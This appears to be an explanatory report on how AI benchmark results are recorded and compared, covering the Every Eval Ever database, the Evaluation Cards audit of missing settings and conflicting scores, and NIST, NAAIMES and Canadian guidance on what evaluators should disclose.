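STREAM relies on someone at the developer writing a full description of each test, but much of that information already exists as data. Testers usually run benchmarks with an evaluation harness, software that gives the model the questions, scores its answers and logs the settings. A program can copy these details from the log into a standard record, so nobody has to remember them.

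Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) proposed such a record and a public database of results in *Every Eval Ever*. One of their examples shows why the record is needed. Published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8. The model and test were nominally the same, but the testers used different harnesses.

### From log to record

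Each record in Every Eval Ever describes one run of a test on one model. The record is a JSON file, a kind of text file that programs can read easily, and its fields fall into five groups.

| Group | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the result came from a log or a publication |
| Model | Name, developer, and the service or software that ran the model |
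| Settings | Temperature (how random the answers are), maximum answer length |
| Results | Score, uncertainty, the range of the scale, and whether lower is better |
| Individual questions | Each prompt, answer and score, in an optional second file |

The field that records whether a lower score is better matters because 0.31 would be a good score on a test for toxic language but a poor one on a coding test.

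Seven of the nine top-level fields are required, including the model, the harness and the results. The settings are optional, so the database can include older results whose settings nobody published. The test date is also optional, but the record's creation date is required.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design and about 110 commented informally. A field was included only if it appeared in at least one existing harness or publication, and if most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score and expected that others could supply it. Like the OECD's method of choosing incident criteria, these requirements favour information that people already report.

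Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, three widely used harnesses. Volunteers have added others for public leaderboards. Software then checks that each record has the required fields and that each entry is the right type, but it can't verify that the entries are true.

Converters also have to handle gaps in a log. If the log has no numeric score for a question, the lm-eval-harness converter enters zero and marks the answer as wrong, so a missing score looks the same as a wrong answer. If a HELM log has no time for the test, the converter substitutes the time of the conversion, which could make an old result look recent.

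### What the database holds

By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, but most did not come from harness logs that a converter could read. About 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. If a paper omits the sampling temperature, converting its results to a standard format doesn't recover it.

The temperature and the maximum answer length are each filled in for an average of 23% of results, and the service that ran the model for 27%. These averages weight each of the 31 formats in which the results arrived equally. If each result is weighted equally instead, the service is missing or unknown for over 98%. The two methods can give very different figures. For example, if one format had 99,000 results that never named the service and another had 1,000 that always did, the average by format would be 50% and the average by result 1%.

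The database nominally covers 22,235 models, but some are duplicates. Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each.

Even an exact model name doesn't help if the name of the metric is ambiguous. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp(total loss / number of units)

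The loss is a penalty for poor predictions. Some evaluation scripts divide it by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words a model processes), and others by the number of words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. A researcher who measured the original model one way and a compressed version the other way could wrongly conclude that compression had damaged the model.

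The optional file on individual questions can reveal errors that an average score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly above zero. On another test, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. The records revealed these discrepancies, but they did not always show the cause when the original log lacked details of how the model was running.

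Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, assuming 1,000 short questions per test and no agents.

### What "a score on MATH" refers to

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website on this database. The website combines the run data with catalogues of models and descriptions of benchmarks. A language model drafts the descriptions from the benchmarks' papers and online repositories. Several people worked on both the database and the website.

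The website replaces the usual combination of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five levels. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH.

| Level | Entry | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Family | MATH | A group of related tests |
| Composite | Artificial Analysis | The collection in which the result appears |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | One set of problems |
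| Split | Advanced maths | A part of that set |
| Metric | Accuracy | The scoring rule |

A benchmark doesn't have to belong to a composite. A reader can tell from the path that the claim concerns one part of one test in the family, and that a score on a different part doesn't contradict it.

Even so, scores with the same path can differ. Three organisations have reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest comes from Artificial Analysis, which is also the source of the 99.4% in the example. Reuel and colleagues don't explain why those two figures differ, but the cause could be different settings or different parts of the test. Readers need the settings as well as the path to compare the scores.

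The software also has to recognise different names for the same thing. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names each for models, metrics and benchmarks, and found that the software handled 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metric names and only 77.4% of benchmark names. If the errors were independent, all three names would be right about 66% of the time, though the rate may well be higher for common names. The team had developed the matching rules on the same collection, so accuracy on new data could be lower.

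### How the fields were chosen

The fields came from a systematic review that began with 748 papers and kept 52, published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and classified each one. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.865 to 0.895 for the categories that allowed only one label. The team then sorted the recommendations into five stages: design, preparation, execution, maintenance, and publication.

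Many of the recommendations concern work that has no public record, such as pilot runs. Reuel and colleagues left these recommendations to other documents because a compulsory form would have brought back the paperwork they blame for the low use of earlier reporting tools. Their measure of documentation uses 28 fields.

They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, whom they recruited through their own networks. The paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in some places and 10 in others. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a result, while all the policy participants wanted to know who had reported it. The website therefore has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language summary for everyone else.

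The summary can be misleading. For ordinary tests, the reproducibility warning appears if the temperature or maximum answer length is missing, but readers of the plain-language version are told that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. A tester who published the full prompt but forgot the temperature could get the same warning.

### The audit and its denominators

Reuel and colleagues used the website to audit public reporting as of June 2026. They count 101,955 results in the main text and 101,843 in the abstract. The difference is too small to matter, and none of the four main findings uses the total as its denominator.

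| Finding | Denominator |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path |
| The median benchmark's documentation is 10.7% complete | 635 benchmarks |
| 98.2% have only one reporter | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| 51.9% have scores that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric for the same model |

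**Missing settings.** The basic settings are the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also need details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, but no agent result in the collection included either.

A missing setting doesn't always matter. For some multiple-choice tests, a harness picks the option the model gives the highest probability instead of having it write an answer, so temperature and answer length don't affect the score. A result can also include both settings and still be impossible to repeat if it omits the exact prompt or how much reasoning the model did, which the check doesn't cover. The 96.5% is good evidence that people seldom publish these two settings, but it isn't the share of results that can't be reproduced.

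An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected for the CORE-Bench Hard test, replacing one agent program with Claude Code substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another.

Developers' own reports appear to be less complete than those of outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers' results included none of the basic settings, while outsiders' results included 16.6% of them on average. This might partly reflect how the results reached the database, since a harness log preserves settings that a launch announcement usually leaves out.

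**Incomplete documentation.** The 10.7% corresponds to three of the 28 fields. Each benchmark counts once, whether one person uses it or thousands do.

This figure depends more on the database's coverage than on what benchmark developers publish. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an AI-drafted description, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks on which someone has tested GPT-5, those with a description are 93% complete and the others 11%. If the software drafted equally full descriptions for another 150 benchmarks, the median could rise to around 90% even if developers published nothing more.

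Like a STREAM score, the completeness score doesn't measure rigour. Reuel and colleagues avoid grades and pass marks partly to discourage developers from presenting a high score as proof of a good test.

A pair with one reporter has no independent confirmation in the database, but somebody may have published one elsewhere. The software can also miss a second report that is in the database. If it fails to recognise that two names refer to the same benchmark, it counts one pair with two reporters as two pairs with one reporter each.

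About 900 pairs have scores from several organisations, but only 181 groups of scores could be compared, presumably because the organisations often reported different metrics. In 94 of those groups (52%), the scores differed by more than the threshold. The paper also gives a much lower figure of 7.2%, which is the share of the roughly 900 pairs in which any metric differed by that much.

The threshold is 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of how many questions the test has. On a 30-question test, two extra mistakes exceed it, so some of the disagreements could be due to chance.

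Others may come from mismatched models. In the paper's example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a test called MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones. The 181 groups are also a tiny and unrepresentative part of the collection, so the 51.9% can't be applied to the rest.

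The collection over-represents English-language tests and the most advanced models. It includes only results that someone contributed or that software gathered from public sources. Results that companies keep private could be better or worse documented.

### Official guidance on what to record

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the US standards agency's voluntary guidance for testers. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. Reuel and colleagues' reference list gives AI 800-2 the title of a different NIST document, on managing misuse risk.

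NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a separate draft about another kind of test.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), through which nine countries and the EU cooperate on AI testing, built on the January draft. Its *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results. It recommends keeping the full logs of both the tested model and any AI model that graded the answers, along with the exact version of the evaluation code.

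*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote for the AAIMES Network, recommends five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

The table compares these two documents with the Every Eval Ever record and the settings that Evaluation Cards checks for ordinary tests.

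| Information | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards check | NAAIMES guidance | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name compulsory | Not part of the check | Version and provider | Version |
| Temperature | Optional | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Yes |
| Maximum answer length | Optional | Yes | Under "all relevant protocol settings" | Under other settings |
| Prompts | Optional | No | Yes | Yes |
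| Reasoning effort | Optional | No | Yes | Under other settings |
| Scoring method | Compulsory | No | Yes | Yes, including any AI grader's prompt and version |
| Uncertainty | Optional | No | Yes | Yes, for almost all tests |
| Answers to each question | Optional | No | Yes, in full logs | Not listed |
| Tester's relationship to the developer | Has a field | Separate label | Not listed | Yes |

The official documents call for much more information than the database does because they are for people planning a new test, who can still save the settings. A database of old results would be nearly empty if it rejected incomplete ones. But a harness could check new runs against the stricter list and warn the tester before starting if a setting was missing from the log.

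Uncertainty is a good candidate for a required field in new records. In an example from the Canadian advice, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. The field would also have to include how the uncertainty was calculated. NIST's report AI 800-3, which analyses 22 AI models on three benchmarks, finds that a more complex statistical model often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

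Some NAAIMES recommendations concern information that a harness log may not contain. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions that they use for the final score, the score can be too high. NAAIMES therefore recommends separate sets of questions for adjustment and for the final test, and a record of the settings that testers tried and discarded. The log of the final run might show the prompt and temperature used, but not the 50 prompts tried before it. NAAIMES also recommends reporting any sign in a model's answers that it had detected that it was being tested.

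According to the Canadian advice, overly rigid templates can encourage gaming. It also recommends keeping a large share of test questions private so they stay out of training data. This conflicts with the most useful part of Every Eval Ever, the file on individual questions, which has a required field for the question itself. A developer with a private test would have to withhold the file or redact the questions.

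The format already has a partial solution, an optional field for a hash. Software calculates this code from the question and its reference answer, and nobody can easily work out the original text from it. If the format accepted a hash and a score without the question, two laboratories with access to a private test could check whether they had used the same questions and find where their results differed, without publishing the test.
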